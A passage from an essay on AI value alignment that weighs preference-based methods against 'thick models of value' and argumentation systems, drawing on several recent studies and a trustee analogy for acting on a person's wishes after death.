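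*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and suggests that most of the field describes its work differently. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. But the reviewers found the papers, which date from 2016 to 2024, through citations of four well-known works, mostly about training on human feedback. This method uses preferences and rewards by design, so the last two figures aren't surprising. The raters also often disagreed. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 51 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53 per cent of papers did so means little. The review is decent evidence that researchers rarely say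 what they mean by values, but it doesn't test whether a better definition would produce better systems.

Reasons have an advantage over rankings because they can help us work out what someone would want in a situation they hadn't considered. If the farmer had mentioned that she raises cattle for beef, the helper could have worked out before the sorted semen arrived that she wouldn't want only female calves. Similarly, if a woman says she runs to keep her heart healthy, we can tell what she would think of a pill that does the same. This is a main argument Edelman and colleagues give for "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how their values support one another. They expect such models to guide decisions in situations that nobody had in mind when stating the values.

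Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer asked participants what they would pay attention to when making the choice. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out to care whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't selected.

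That agreement is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the participants understood the girl's situation and were choosing how to talk to her, which people can agree about while disagreeing about abortion. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". Their applications are assistants, markets and regulation, and nobody has used the method to ask about lives 500 years from now.

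It would probably help with some distant questions. A new technology often changes the means without changing people's reasons, as the pill does. Edelman and colleagues also suggest that people can sometimes settle a conflict between two values by finding a more comprehensive one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may realise that she cares about respect for the other person, which explains when each should come first. The woman might find such a value behind her conflicting answers about the clinics, the sea wall and the trust.

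She might also not find one. The argument from time and the argument from ties were both reasons, yet she reached opposite conclusions depending on which she heard first. For questions far from past experience, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formal systems of argument, in which a program works out which arguments can be defended against counterarguments. If each of her two arguments counts against the other, such a program finds two defensible positions, one for each argument, and can't choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect conflicts like this and think keeping both positions open may be important for avoiding dogmatism.

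Switching from preferences to principles helps even less in population ethics. Arrhenius's conditions are already principles, and people can give good reasons for all of them. Norms have a further weakness, because on several of the accounts Edelman and colleagues draw on, a norm gets its authority from a community that accepts and practises it. No community has a practice for dividing property between a woman and her copy, or for deciding how many people should ever live.

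Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give more useful guidance. Their ideal assistant doesn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person understand them and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. While the woman is alive, this describes fairly well how the helper should treat her uncertainty about the future, and the helper can act this way without a theory of what she would finally prefer.

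After her death, the closest role is that of a trustee, for which the law has developed standards over centuries. A trustee must keep the money safe, avoid profiting from it and deal fairly with present and future beneficiaries. But these duties begin only after the person who set up the trust has said who the beneficiaries are.
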